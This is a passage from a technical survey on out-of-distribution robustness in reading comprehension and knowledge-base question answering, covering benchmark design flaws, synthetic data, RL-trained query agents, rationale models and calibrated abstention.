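*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) argues that many reported out-of-distribution gains come from the way researchers run the test. Its example is VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images. The dataset's creators arranged the training and test sets so that answers common for a question type in training are rare for that type in the test. If most "Is there a...?" questions have the answer "yes" in training, most have the answer "no" in the test.

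They make three criticisms:

- Researchers knew how the split worked and built methods that exploit it, for example by steering a model away from the common training answers.
- VQA-CP has no official validation set, so researchers chose their settings, and when to stop training, by looking at the OOD test score.
- They took the i.i.d. score from a second copy of the model, retrained on another dataset, VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced.

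To show how much the first problem matters, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the image and picks an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It got 83.3% of the yes/no questions right on the OOD test, while the best published method in their comparison got 72.8%. On held-out yes/no questions from the training distribution, the program got 55.4% right.

They also built a more realistic method that pairs each training question with a random image and penalizes the model for still giving the right answer. This discourages answers based on the question alone. These are overall accuracies for the version that did best on the OOD test:

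| Training method | Held-out training-source questions | OOD test | After retraining on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.7 | 38.8 | 59.9 |
| Random images | 54.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 |

This method loses 10.5 points when the same copy of the model is tested on both distributions. The usual way of reporting results would show a loss of only 2.7 points, alongside a gain of 16.6. A milder setting looked more like a real improvement. On questions other than numerical and yes/no ones, it gained two points on the out-of-distribution test and lost a little over two on held-out questions.

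Clark and colleagues' results are among those affected. Their largest gain, from 39.2% to 52.1%, was on VQA-CP with a weak model that used the same question types as the split. They also acknowledge that they used the test set to choose the penalty's strength in every experiment, including the one that produced the nine-point gain on AddSent. A developer without the test questions might not match that gain.

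The product of experts has no such setting to tune, but its gain on AddSent depended partly on knowledge of the test. The weak model left out pronouns and numbers because the distracting sentences never repeat the ones in the question. Without that adjustment, the gain was 1.9 points instead of 4.6. The third criticism doesn't apply to the SQuAD figures, which come from the same trained model.

*Beat the AI* has a milder version of the second problem. Bartolo and colleagues tuned their models on validation questions from DROP and Natural Questions before testing on other questions from those datasets, which a developer couldn't do if the source were unknown. The first criticism applies less to the *MultiQA* mixture, because its design doesn't depend on how the new datasets differ from the old ones.

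### Counterfactual examples

A developer can also train on pairs of examples that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, if a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 1987, the questions "When did it open?" and "When did it close?" share almost all their words, so a system that only looks for a date can get both right only by luck. Gardner and colleagues used the same kind of edits for contrast sets, but here they go into the training data.

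The survey by Yang and colleagues reports that human-written pairs reduced models' reliance on misleading cues in text classification. The evidence for question answering is thinner. In the comparison by Teney and colleagues, their earlier method of training on counterfactual examples scored 46.8% on the VQA-CP test, eight points above ordinary training, but lost about two points on held-out questions. Most of the gain was on yes/no questions, which are the easiest to get right by exploiting the benchmark. Accuracy rose by 21.5 points on those questions and by only two on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers.

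Testing this approach raises another difficulty. Clark and colleagues point out that a model can easily do well on AddSent if its training data include similar distracting sentences. Likewise, testing a model on the same kind of edit it was trained on is no longer an OOD test. A convincing test would need kinds of edits that are absent from the training examples.

### The BOSS comparison

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the broadest comparison of training methods in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five language tasks, each with one training dataset and three out-of-distribution test datasets. They chose test datasets that differed from the training data and caused large performance drops, so the drops are larger than a typical change of source would cause.

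For question answering, models train on SQuAD and take tests on AdversarialQA (the *Beat the AI* questions), NewsQA and SearchQA. Yuan and colleagues tried three robust-training methods on this task. FreeLB adds small disturbances to the word vectors during training, chosen to make the model's job harder. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already answers confidently. Label smoothing discourages the model from becoming completely certain. The table gives F1 scores for these methods on a T5 model, followed by two larger models for comparison:

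| System | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.1 | 51.2 | 63.8 | 37.5 |
| FreeLB | 93.5 | 51.1 | 65.0 | 39.6 |
| Focal loss | 93.0 | 50.6 | 64.0 | 36.0 |
| Label smoothing | 93.3 | 50.9 | 64.0 | 34.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, T5 with 3 billion parameters | 94.4 | 57.5 | 66.4 | 34.8 |
| text-davinci-003, SQuAD examples in the prompt | 82.3 | 57.6 | 54.8 | 69.6 |

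None of the three methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on all three out-of-distribution datasets. FreeLB came closest, with gains of one to two points on two of them, but differences that small could come from the random seed. Using a larger model raised scores on AdversarialQA and NewsQA more than any of the training methods did, but lowered the score on SearchQA.

BOSS didn't try multi-dataset training, and it tested debiasing only on tasks other than question answering. A debiasing method based on Clark and colleagues' did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on almost every dataset in those tests. On the sentence-pair dataset MNLI, accuracy on matching data fell from 89.4% to 77.7%. The method also got exactly the same score, 17.79, on two of the out-of-distribution datasets for that task. This may be due to a failed run or a copying error, so these results are weak evidence against debiasing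 in general.

Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuned models for questions like those in training and prompted large models for questions from a different distribution. For question answering, that advice rests mostly on SearchQA. The prompted OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, led the 3-billion-parameter T5 by 35 points there, but the two were level on AdversarialQA, and T5 led by 12 points on NewsQA. A large model may be able to answer many of SearchQA's quiz questions without the snippets, or its pretraining data may have included the questions. Text-davinci-003 is also several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to the choice between prompting and fine-tuning in late 2026.

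## Synthetic questions and interactive training for knowledge bases

Developers of knowledge-base systems, unlike developers of text systems, can create training data by using a program to write valid queries for any relation in the knowledge base, including relations that no labelled question uses. A language model can then phrase those queries as questions. A system can also run its own queries on the knowledge base during training and learn from the results.

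### GAIN

Shu and Yu developed GAIN, which adds synthetic questions to the training data of an existing KBQA system. It has four steps:

1. A program samples queries and single facts from any part of Freebase, including subjects that the target dataset leaves out.
2. The researchers fine-tune T5 on existing KBQA datasets in reverse, so that it reads a query and writes a question.
3. T5 writes a question for each sampled query.
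4. The KBQA system trains on the synthetic pairs first and on the real dataset afterwards.

They applied GAIN to TIARA. These are F1 scores on the test sets, and the WebQSP row is for systems trained on GrailQA:

| Test questions | TIARA | TIARA with GAIN | With GAIN and a larger T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA i.i.d. | 90.6 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| GrailQA compositional | 76.5 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| GrailQA zero-shot | 73.9 | 76.4 | 77.8 |
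| GraphQuestions | 41.2 | 49.5 | 53.0 |
| WebQSP | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.8 |

GAIN added 8.3 points on GraphQuestions, where almost every test question needs an unseen schema item. On GrailQA, it added 2.5 points at the zero-shot level and made almost no difference at the i.i.d. level. The effect was clearest on SimpleQuestions-Balance, where a system only has to pick one relation. BERT's accuracy on unseen relations there rose from 81.5% to 89.1%, slightly above its 87.8% on seen ones.

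The WebQSP score barely moved, probably because GAIN exposes a system to more of Freebase's schema but not to the way people type questions into a search engine. Shu and Yu acknowledge that the synthetic questions inherit the style of the datasets T5 learned from and are less varied than questions written by people.

GAIN also made results on GraphQuestions less consistent across wordings of the same query. The average standard deviation of F1 rose from 0.157 to 0.170, and to 0.200 with the larger T5. Shu and Yu suggest that the system may have become more sensitive to particular phrases. But some of the rise may come from queries that used to fail in every wording and now work in some. On GrailQA, where TIARA already did well, the deviation fell slightly, from 0.066 to 0.061.

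### FlexKBQA

Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *FlexKBQA*, combined synthetic questions with real questions that had no labels:

1. A program fills query templates with entities and relations from the knowledge base, checking as it goes that the query can return something.
2. The language model gpt-3.5-turbo sees 25 labelled examples and phrases each query as a question. This produced 6,184 pairs for Freebase.
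3. RnG-KBQA trains on these pairs, then writes queries for the unlabelled questions.
4. A program discards a query if it fails, returns nothing, uses relations that don't resemble the question's wording, or gives a different answer from the one gpt-3.5-turbo gives from memory.
5. RnG-KBQA trains again with the remaining pairs added. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the score stops rising, after about six rounds.

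Steps 3 to 5 are called self-training. If the finished system gets no answer from the knowledge base, it returns the language model's own answer. These are F1 scores on GrailQA's test set, and each of the middle rows adds to the one above it:

| Training | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 labelled questions | 24.8 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 21.3 |
| Synthetic questions added | 61.8 | 54.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
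| Self-training added | 75.3 | 64.1 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Language model's own answers added | 75.8 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| RnG-KBQA with all 44,337 labelled questions | 89.0 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 74.4 |

With the full set of labels, RnG-KBQA scored 13 points higher than FlexKBQA at the i.i.d. level but only one point higher at the zero-shot level. The comparison is slightly uneven because the two systems used different entity linkers, and FlexKBQA's linker had been trained on GrailQA.

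Besides its 25 labelled examples, FlexKBQA used all the questions in GrailQA's original training set, without their queries. A company with a log of users' questions could supply similar unlabelled data, but one launching a new product would have to rely on synthetic questions alone. The version of FlexKBQA that did so scored 57.7, about the same as Pangu with ten examples. The 25 labelled examples made little difference on GrailQA, where FlexKBQA scored 68.9 without any.

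Real questions helped on WebQSP, where GAIN's synthetic ones had not. With no labelled examples, self-training on unlabelled WebQSP questions raised F1 from 33.4 to 45.7. This supports the idea that wording was the obstacle, although some of the unlabelled questions probably paraphrase test questions. With 100 labelled examples, FlexKBQA reached an F1 of 60.6.

With 100 labelled examples, FlexKBQA reached 46.8% accuracy on KQA Pro, a dataset built on Wikidata. Without the language model's own answers, its accuracy was 33.3%, so more than a quarter of its correct answers came from the model's memory rather than from a query.

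### KBQA-R1's actions and training

Without access to the knowledge base, a language model depends heavily on what its prompt contains. Shu and Yu gave GPT-3.5 candidate queries and schema items for each GrailQA question. The model copied about 80% of its predictions from the prompt, and these had an average F1 of 86.2, compared with 30.3 for the rest.

GRASP dealt with this by letting a general-purpose model search the knowledge base itself. *KBQA-R1* trains a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to do something similar. The model can take six kinds of action: follow a relation from an entity, intersect two sets, pick the largest or smallest item, compare values with a number, restrict results by time, and count. Each action extends an S-expression, which a program then runs on Freebase.

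Another program compares each relation the model proposes with the relations attached to the current entity and gives the closest match a similarity score. If the score is 0.95 or above, the program uses the match. Between 0.3 and 0.95, it uses the match and lists alternatives. Below 0.3, it rejects the action and shows the model nearby relations.

For example, one GrailQA question asks which short stories share a character with "Doing Clarence a Bit of Good":

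1. The model tries to follow `book.book_character.character_appearing` from the story. The program replaces this with `book.book_character.appears_in_stories` and returns the character Reggie Pepper.
2. The model follows `book.short_story.characters` from Reggie Pepper and gets seven stories.
3. It intersects them with the class of short stories, and all seven remain.
4. It leaves out the story named in the question and answers with the other six, which is correct.

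The model removed the seventh story while writing its answer, so no query returned the final set of six.

Training begins with a warm start, in which the small model is fine-tuned on example solutions, because an untrained model makes too many invalid queries to learn much from its own attempts. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B, produces these solutions from the training questions. At each step it gets the correct next action as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The researchers keep the solutions with an F1 above 0.9 and the right format, and delete the hints before fine-tuning. With hints, 67% of the GrailQA solutions passed this filter, compared with 39% without them.

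The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward for an attempt is the F1 of its final answer, plus up to 0.1 for correct formatting if the F1 is above zero. The model tries each question five times. The training method, GRPO, then gives attempt i an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of the n attempts at that question:

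Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ

Suppose the five rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 0.6, 0 and 0. The average is 0.56, so the advantages are 0.54, 0.54, 0.04, −0.56 and −0.56. Training makes the text of the first three attempts more likely and the text of the last two less likely. If all five attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Which parts of KBQA-R1 matter

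KBQA-R1 had an overall F1 of 86.1 on GrailQA's validation set. The researchers then removed one part at a time:

| Version | WebQSP | GraphQuestions | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.4 | 53.8 | 86.1 |
| All actions written in a single turn | 63.2 | 34.1 | 49.8 |
| No relation checking | 64.1 | 37.7 | 67.1 |
| No warm start | 75.2 | 47.3 | 75.1 |
| Warm start without hints | 78.9 | 49.2 | 78.3 |
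| No reinforcement learning | 72.1 | 47.8 | 80.2 |

Interaction with the knowledge base mattered most. On GrailQA, making the model write every action without seeing any results lowered the score by 36 points, while removing reinforcement learning lowered it by six. The warm-start data also had a large effect. On GrailQA, a model with the better warm start and no reinforcement learning beat one that had reinforcement learning after the weaker warm start. Reinforcement learning helped more on WebQSP, where it added 11 points. The paper doesn't break these results down by level, so they don't show how much each part helps with unseen relations.

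The researchers also moved the WebQSP test from Freebase to Wikidata. KBQA-R1's first answer was correct for 88.2% of questions with Freebase and 77.3% with Wikidata. Think-on-Graph, an earlier system that explores a knowledge base through prompts without fine-tuning, fell from 76.2% to 68.6%. Much of KBQA-R1's drop may therefore come from differences between the two knowledge bases rather than from its training on Freebase.

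### GAPD's feedback on individual steps

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the model picks the right relation first and the wrong one second, training discourages both. Sun and colleagues designed GAPD to give more precise feedback by using the correct query that comes with each training question.

They turn the correct query into a series of actions and record which entities each action reaches. When the model reaches nearly the same entities in its own attempt, a program can tell which correct action should come next. It adds that action to the prompt as a hint and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token it actually wrote. If p is a token's probability without the hint and p_hint is its probability with it, the token's advantage becomes:

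Aᵢ + 0.5 × ln(p_hint / p)

The logarithm is limited to between −2 and 2. If a token has a probability of 0.6 without the hint and 0.1 with it, the logarithm is −1.79 and the token's advantage falls by 0.90. In one example, a question was about islands "larger than" a given length, but the model wrote a comparison that also allows equal lengths. The token for that comparison received the largest penalty. The program gives no hint-based feedback when the model's action reaches the same entities as the correct one, so the model can still use other valid routes.

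GAPD scored 93.8 F1 on i.i.d. questions, 87.0 on compositional questions and 88.7 on zero-shot questions, beating KBQA-R1 by 2.3, 4.5 and 3.5 points. Its overall F1 was 89.5. When hints were assigned by turn number instead of by matching entities, overall F1 fell to 81.2, below KBQA-R1's score without any hints. GAPD needs a correct query for every training question and took about 50% longer to train.

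### KnowCoder-A1 needs only answers

*KnowCoder-A1* trains a model without supplying correct queries. Stronger models attempt the questions, and the researchers fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the solutions that reached a correct answer. They then apply reinforcement learning, at first with a reward that favours precision. If the model returns only one of two correct answers, that reward is 0.83, whereas F1 would be 0.67. Later in training, the reward switches to F1, which penalises missing answers more.

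The model used 3,563 GrailQA questions, about a twelfth of the usual number, and roughly 7,100 from two other datasets. Its overall F1 on 600 GrailQA questions was 80.5, with 81.1 on i.i.d., 70.6 on compositional and 84.1 on zero-shot questions.

The researchers also tried penalising the model when a search timed out or used a relation it hadn't yet seen in the knowledge base. Overall F1 fell from 80.5 to 73.0, and they suspect the penalties discouraged useful exploration. GAPD's feedback on individual steps may have worked better because it depended on where the model was on a route to the answer, whereas these penalties applied to any attempt that broke a general rule.

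### General-purpose models with KBQA-R1's tools

Both papers also report a 2026 test in which four general-purpose models used KBQA-R1's actions and relation checking without any fine-tuning on the datasets. Compared with writing SPARQL directly, the tools raised the models' F1 by 6 to 12 points on GrailQA and by 16 to 24 points on WebQSP.

Sun and colleagues give GrailQA results by level. The table compares them with results for fine-tuned systems on the validation set:

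| System | GrailQA questions used in training | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIARA | About 44,000 | 91.2 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| KBQA-R1 | About 44,000 | 91.5 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| GAPD | About 44,000 | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
| KnowCoder-A1 | 3,563 | 81.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | No fine-tuning | 68.6 | 68.8 | 81.9 |
| gpt-5.3-codex | No fine-tuning | 64.3 | 65.6 | 79.6 |
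| Kimi-K2.5 | No fine-tuning | 70.1 | 65.7 | 78.0 |
| GLM-5 | No fine-tuning | 62.1 | 64.4 | 75.5 |

The older fine-tuned systems did best on i.i.d. questions, but all four general-purpose models did best on zero-shot ones. Claude's zero-shot score was 13.3 points higher than its i.i.d. score.

That difference is uncertain because the test used only 200 GrailQA questions. For three of the models, the exact-match percentages fit groups of 50 i.i.d., 35 compositional and 115 zero-shot questions. Claude would then have answered 31, 22 and 91 of these correctly, or 144 of 200, which matches its reported overall score of 72.0%. The figures for gpt-5.3-codex don't fit these groups, perhaps because some of its runs failed.

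Claude's 13.3-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points at this sample size, using a normal approximation, so Claude might do equally well at both levels. The margin could be wider if several of the 200 questions share a query template. The other three models' results follow the same order, but they answered the same questions, so they add less evidence than three separate tests would.

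The comparison between Claude and KBQA-R1 is more informative. KBQA-R1 scored 22.9 points higher than Claude at the i.i.d. level, well outside the 13-point margin of error on Claude's score for 50 questions. At the zero-shot level it led by 3.3 points, within a margin of error of seven. Its lead was about 20 points larger at the i.i.d. level, with a margin of error of about 15. Fine-tuning on GrailQA seems to have helped much more with familiar questions than with unseen relations.

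### Learning a dataset's conventions

For a model that never trained on GrailQA, the three levels do not reflect how familiar the questions are, and the i.i.d. group may be harder. If so, the usual gap between i.i.d. and zero-shot scores understates how much fine-tuned systems benefit from familiar questions.

Part of that benefit probably comes from learning a dataset's conventions. Freebase often has several relations that could fit a question, but the reference query uses only one. A fine-tuned system can learn which one from training questions with the same template, while a model without that training may choose another reasonable relation and get no credit. *KnowCoder-A1* describes another such convention in WebQSP, where present-tense questions have an unstated time limit because Freebase's facts end in 2015. The model often missed that limit, even after training.

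KBQA-R1 also scored higher than the general-purpose models on the other datasets. On the 200 WebQSP questions, it scored 84.2, and the best general-purpose model, Claude, scored 76.7. On the 100 GraphQuestions questions, where the training set helps little with the relations in the test, KBQA-R1 scored 55.4 and Kimi scored 53.3. A two-point difference on only 100 questions could easily be noise.

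No experiment has isolated the effect of conventions. One test would have people judge the general-purpose models' i.i.d. answers that were marked wrong, without showing them the reference answers. If many of these answers were based on reasonable readings of the question, the scoring would partly explain the low i.i.d. scores. Alternatively, the scores might be low because the i.i.d. questions need longer queries or contain more mistakes.

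A system trained on a different dataset shows a similar, weaker pattern. In *KGFR*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a retriever on ComplexWebQuestions, a harder dataset derived from WebQSP, and tested it on 1,000 GrailQA questions without further training. A language model first describes each relation in plain English, for example that `sports.sport.teams` links a sport to the teams that play it. The retriever uses these descriptions to search outwards from the question's entities, then gives a language model 20 likely answers with supporting facts, and more if requested.

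KGFR scored 79.4 on i.i.d. questions, 74.8 on compositional questions and 82.4 on zero-shot questions. These figures appear to be the percentage of questions whose first answer was correct, so they aren't comparable with F1. The three-point difference between the i.i.d. and zero-shot scores is within sampling error. Both datasets use Freebase, and KGFR searched a reduced version with about 431,000 entities, so this tested it on new questions but not on a new knowledge base.

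### Comparing recent scores with older ones

Like KBQA-R1, GAPD and KnowCoder-A1 receive the correct entities along with the question. TIARA relies on an entity linker, which caused 46% of the errors its developers examined. TIARA's exact match on the validation set is 75.3%, so correcting that share of its errors would raise it to at most about 87%, compared with GAPD's 87.8%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that much of GAPD's lead could come from having the entities supplied.

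Those two exact-match figures also measure different things, because KBQA-R1 and GAPD compare answers, while TIARA's figure is based on queries. F1 is the fairer comparison, and KBQA-R1 leads TIARA by only 4.2 points on F1, compared with 8.6 on exact match.

*KnowCoder-A1* seems to use a third meaning of exact match. It reports 83.7% exact match and 80.5 F1 on GrailQA. If exact match required the whole answer set to be right, average F1 could not be the lower of the two, because every exact match would have an F1 of 1. Elsewhere, the paper describes the measure as ensuring that at least one predicted answer is correct. When the researchers used exact match as the reward, the model learned to return too many answers and its F1 fell to 62.8.

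GrailQA scores also depend on which set of questions is used. TIARA's overall F1 is 81.9 on the validation set and 78.5 on the test set. KBQA-R1 and GAPD report validation results, so a score of 86 or 89 on that set isn't directly comparable with an older test score.

Sun and colleagues describe GAPD's 55.1 as the best result on GraphQuestions, but their comparison leaves out the 62.2 scored by Pangu, a T5 model from 2022. The two scores come from different versions of the dataset. Pangu's version uses Freebase from August 2015 and has 2,395 test questions. GAPD's test set has 2,658 questions, and the older systems' scores in its comparison match those that Shu and Yu list for Freebase from July 2013. Shu and Yu report five systems on both versions, and each scores 8% or 9% higher on the 2015 one. A similar increase would put GAPD at about 60, still below Pangu, even though GAPD is given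 the correct entities.

Errors in the datasets also make small differences between high scores hard to interpret. If the 5.6% error rate that Gu and colleagues estimated for GrailQA applies to the reference answers, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 94% on exact match. GAPD already scores 92.8% at the i.i.d. level. Fine-tuned systems may gain from consistent errors, because a mistake in a template's query can appear in both the training and the i.i.d. test questions. At the zero-shot level, no training question shares the template, so a system can't learn the mistake.

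## Explanations, readable queries and declining to answer

Most of the remedies discussed so far try to make systems answer correctly more often. Another line of work tries to make their answers easier to inspect. Supporters of this work argue that a system built to show its evidence will be harder to mislead, that people can check its answers, and that they can use its explanations to predict when it will fail. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

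### Rationale models

In a rationale model, a "rationalizer" picks some sentences from the passage, and a "predictor" answers from those sentences alone. Users can therefore read exactly which part of the passage the predictor received. This might also make the model more robust, because a distracting sentence can't affect the predictor if the rationalizer leaves it out.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this idea with the AddOneSent sentences that Jia and Liang wrote for SQuAD. They put the sentence at the start of the passage in one test and at the end in another. VIB and SPECTRA are two rationale models that learn what to select from the answers alone, and a second version of VIB also learns from labels that mark the sentence containing the answer. The comparison model reads the whole passage. These are F1 scores, averaged over the two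 positions:

| Model | SQuAD | With distracting sentence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 87.2 | 59.1 | 28.1 |
| VIB | 77.1 | 56.5 | 20.6 |
| SPECTRA | 65.5 | 45.5 | 20.0 |
| VIB with labelled sentences | 86.5 | 56.5 | 30.0 |

The whole-passage model scored higher than VIB both before and after the attack. VIB's score dropped by 7.5 points less, but it had started ten points lower.

Labelled sentences brought VIB's ordinary score almost level with the whole-passage model's, but VIB's score no longer dropped less than that model's. On MultiRC, a set of reading questions recast as yes/no questions, labels made the rationalizer better at finding the right evidence but also made it select the distracting sentence more often, 58.7% of the time compared with 35.8% without labels.

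VIB's F1 on SQuAD fell to 72.1 when the added sentence came last and to 40.9 when it came first. Jia and Liang always put it last, so repeating only their test would have made VIB look nearly unaffected.

The rationale models had smaller drops than the whole-passage model on four of the five tasks. The exception was judging hotel reviews for cleanliness, where VIB fell from 94.0% to 59.3% and the whole-passage model from 99.5% to 79.3%. When the added sentence described a car as "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected that adjective 98.5% of the time. A rationale model can evidently learn its own shortcut, in this case selecting any word that seems related to the topic.

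Chen and colleagues got better results by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalizing the rationalizer for selecting them. On MultiRC, VIB with labels then scored 70.3% normally and 65.7% under attack, compared with 70.7% and 63.0% for the ordinary whole-passage model. But a whole-passage model trained with both the labels and the inserted sentences reached 64.8% under attack, so selecting sentences added only about one percentage point. All of these tests add text to a familiar kind of passage instead of using passages from a new source.

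### What a reader can check in a query

An executable query lets a user check which entity the system chose, which relations it followed and which conditions it applied. If the theatre query lacked its capacity condition, anyone who knew the notation could see that. The user can also rerun the query and get the same answer from the stored facts, so the answer doesn't depend on a model's memory.

An action trace such as KBQA-R1's also shows the result of every step. But it covers only the steps the system ran on the knowledge base, so it leaves out changes such as KBQA-R1 dropping a short story while writing its answer.

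A valid, readable query can still answer the wrong question. *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (Patidar, Faldu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Which football leagues share the same football league system as Highland Football League?" The correct query returns seven leagues. After the researchers deleted the relation it needs, a system used `sports.sports_league.sport` instead and returned the 152 leagues that play the same sport.

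That query is well formed. It uses the right league and a relation that exists, and its answers are all football leagues. To spot the error, a reader has to notice that sharing a sport is different from sharing a league system, though the long list of answers may be the better clue. Other substitutions are easier to spot. One system used the relation for rated voltage to answer a question about which power plugs can handle more than 50 Hz.

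Few studies have measured whether people notice such errors, and the most relevant one is discouraging. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) built LinkQ, which uses a language model to turn questions into queries. It shows each query with an explanation, a table of the entities and relations, and a diagram of the path through the knowledge base. Fourteen practitioners with experience of knowledge bases and language models tried it, and the researchers deliberately included questions that the model gets wrong.

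Even the experts tended to trust wrong answers, especially when the diagram matched their own idea of how to search. Some of them made up circumstances in which an obviously wrong answer would be true. Participants with less experience of knowledge bases found little value in the query displays and preferred the chat panel. The study was small and qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often people catch errors or show whether they would have caught more without the displays.

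In a related task, *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (2018) asked people to check claims in documents against a database. They worked about six times faster when a tool suggested queries for each claim than when they wrote their own in SQL, the standard database language. Their F1 for verifying claims was 95.5% with the tool and 39.2% without it. But the tool saved them from writing queries, which is a different benefit from catching a mistake in a query that a system has already run.

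Other studies don't show whether explanations or readable queries help people find errors. In *InteracSPARQL* (2025), 20 participants rated explanations of SPARQL queries for completeness and usefulness. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), a study of people who can read SQL, acknowledges that its data can't show whether users catch a "quietly wrong query". It proposes planting wrong queries and counting how many users accept them. Until someone does this for knowledge bases, the claim that readable queries help people catch wrong answers rests mainly on argument.

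### Coverage and accuracy

A system can also protect users by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. It gives each answer a confidence score and withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers. Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 questions right when it answers them all:

| Threshold | Answered | Correct | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions |
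|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 52 | 70% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 36 | 40% | 90% |

If the confidence scores were perfect, all 60 right answers would rank above the 40 wrong ones. The system could then answer 75 questions with 80% accuracy, because 60/75 = 0.8.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured how close a real system comes to that. They trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on questions drawn half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as TriviaQA or NewsQA. BERT answered about 60% of them correctly.

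The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The alternative is a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first one is right. Theirs was a small classifier that used the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. It learned from 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from another dataset, which was never the one in the test. This table shows the coverage at two levels of accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of datasets:

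| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, after training the model on the other dataset too | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the SQuAD model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Using the full calibrator instead of the model's own probability to decide when to answer raised the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy by nearly eight percentage points. More than five of those points came without training the calibrator on any out-of-distribution questions. Adding a few such questions from an unrelated source contributed the other 2.4.

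The model's own probability did badly because the same value corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. When it was 0.6, about 80% of answers were right on SQuAD and 45% on the other datasets. A single threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. The calibrator had almost no advantage when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from elsewhere.

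The calibrator may work partly by identifying which dataset a question comes from. Removing passage length from its inputs lowered its coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible wrong answers, but passage length also differs a lot between datasets. A calibrator that relies on length could miss a shift that leaves it unchanged.

A developer who can collect labelled questions from the new source itself should probably train the question-answering model on them. Kamath and colleagues found that the retrained model's own probability then worked better than a calibrator.

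### Explanations that predict errors

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, gave a calibrator more information by adding explanations of each answer. Their method needs only a model's inputs and outputs:

1. A program called LIME hides different sets of words in the question and passage and records how the model's prediction changes. From this it estimates how much each word contributed to the answer.
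2. Another program adds up these contributions by type of word. If two proper nouns in the question contributed 0.3 and 0.2, the total for "proper nouns in the question" is 0.5.
3. A small classifier uses the totals to predict whether the answer is right. It learns from 500 labelled questions from the new source.

The important comparison is with a calibrator that knows which types of word are present but not how much they contributed. Ye and Durrett trained RoBERTa on SQuAD and tested it on three other datasets. The last four rows of this table give F1 on the 25% of questions where each score was most confident, averaged over 20 random splits:

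| Confidence score | SQuAD with AddSent | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all questions answered) | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Model's own probability | 72.4 | 82.1 | 79.7 |
| Calibrator with probabilities and lengths | 81.4 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
| Same, with types of word | 82.9 | 84.2 | 80.3 |
| Same, with explanations | 92.3 | 85.4 | 82.6 |

Explanations added nine points on AddSent, whose questions come with distracting sentences, and one to two points on the other datasets. The larger gain makes sense because AddSent creates those sentences by changing names and other key words. A model that gave little weight to the names in the question may have taken its answer from the distracting sentence.

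But Ye and Durrett had trained the calibrator on 500 questions with that same kind of distraction. When they applied it to TriviaQA or HotpotQA without retraining, it did worse than the model's own probability. Calibrators did transfer between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with gains of about one point in F1 averaged over all levels of coverage.

Fine-tuning the model on the same 500 questions and using its own probability worked better than the explanations on two of the three datasets. The explanations are therefore most useful when a developer can't change the model's weights. They are slow to produce, because LIME has to run the model on many altered copies of each question. Since a classifier used these explanations, the gains don't show that a person reading them would spot the same errors.

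### Questions that the knowledge base can't answer

Some questions have no answer in the source. Declining to answer them is a different task from predicting errors. Kamath and colleagues tested their calibrator on a version of SQuAD in which many passages don't contain the answer, and it scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for a trivial baseline.

A knowledge base can be incomplete in two ways. If Freebase had no `capacity` relation, nobody could write a correct query for the theatre question. If it had the relation but no facts about Bob Boyett's productions, the correct query would return nothing. Patidar, Faldu and colleagues created both situations in GrailQAbility, a version of GrailQA, by deleting classes, relations, entities and facts from Freebase until a third of the questions had no answer.

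Systems built for answerable questions do badly on this test. TIARA, trained as usual, gave the right query for 79.2% of the answerable questions but responded correctly to only 9.0% of the unanswerable ones. A correct response to an unanswerable question either reports that no query is possible or gives the correct query, which returns nothing.

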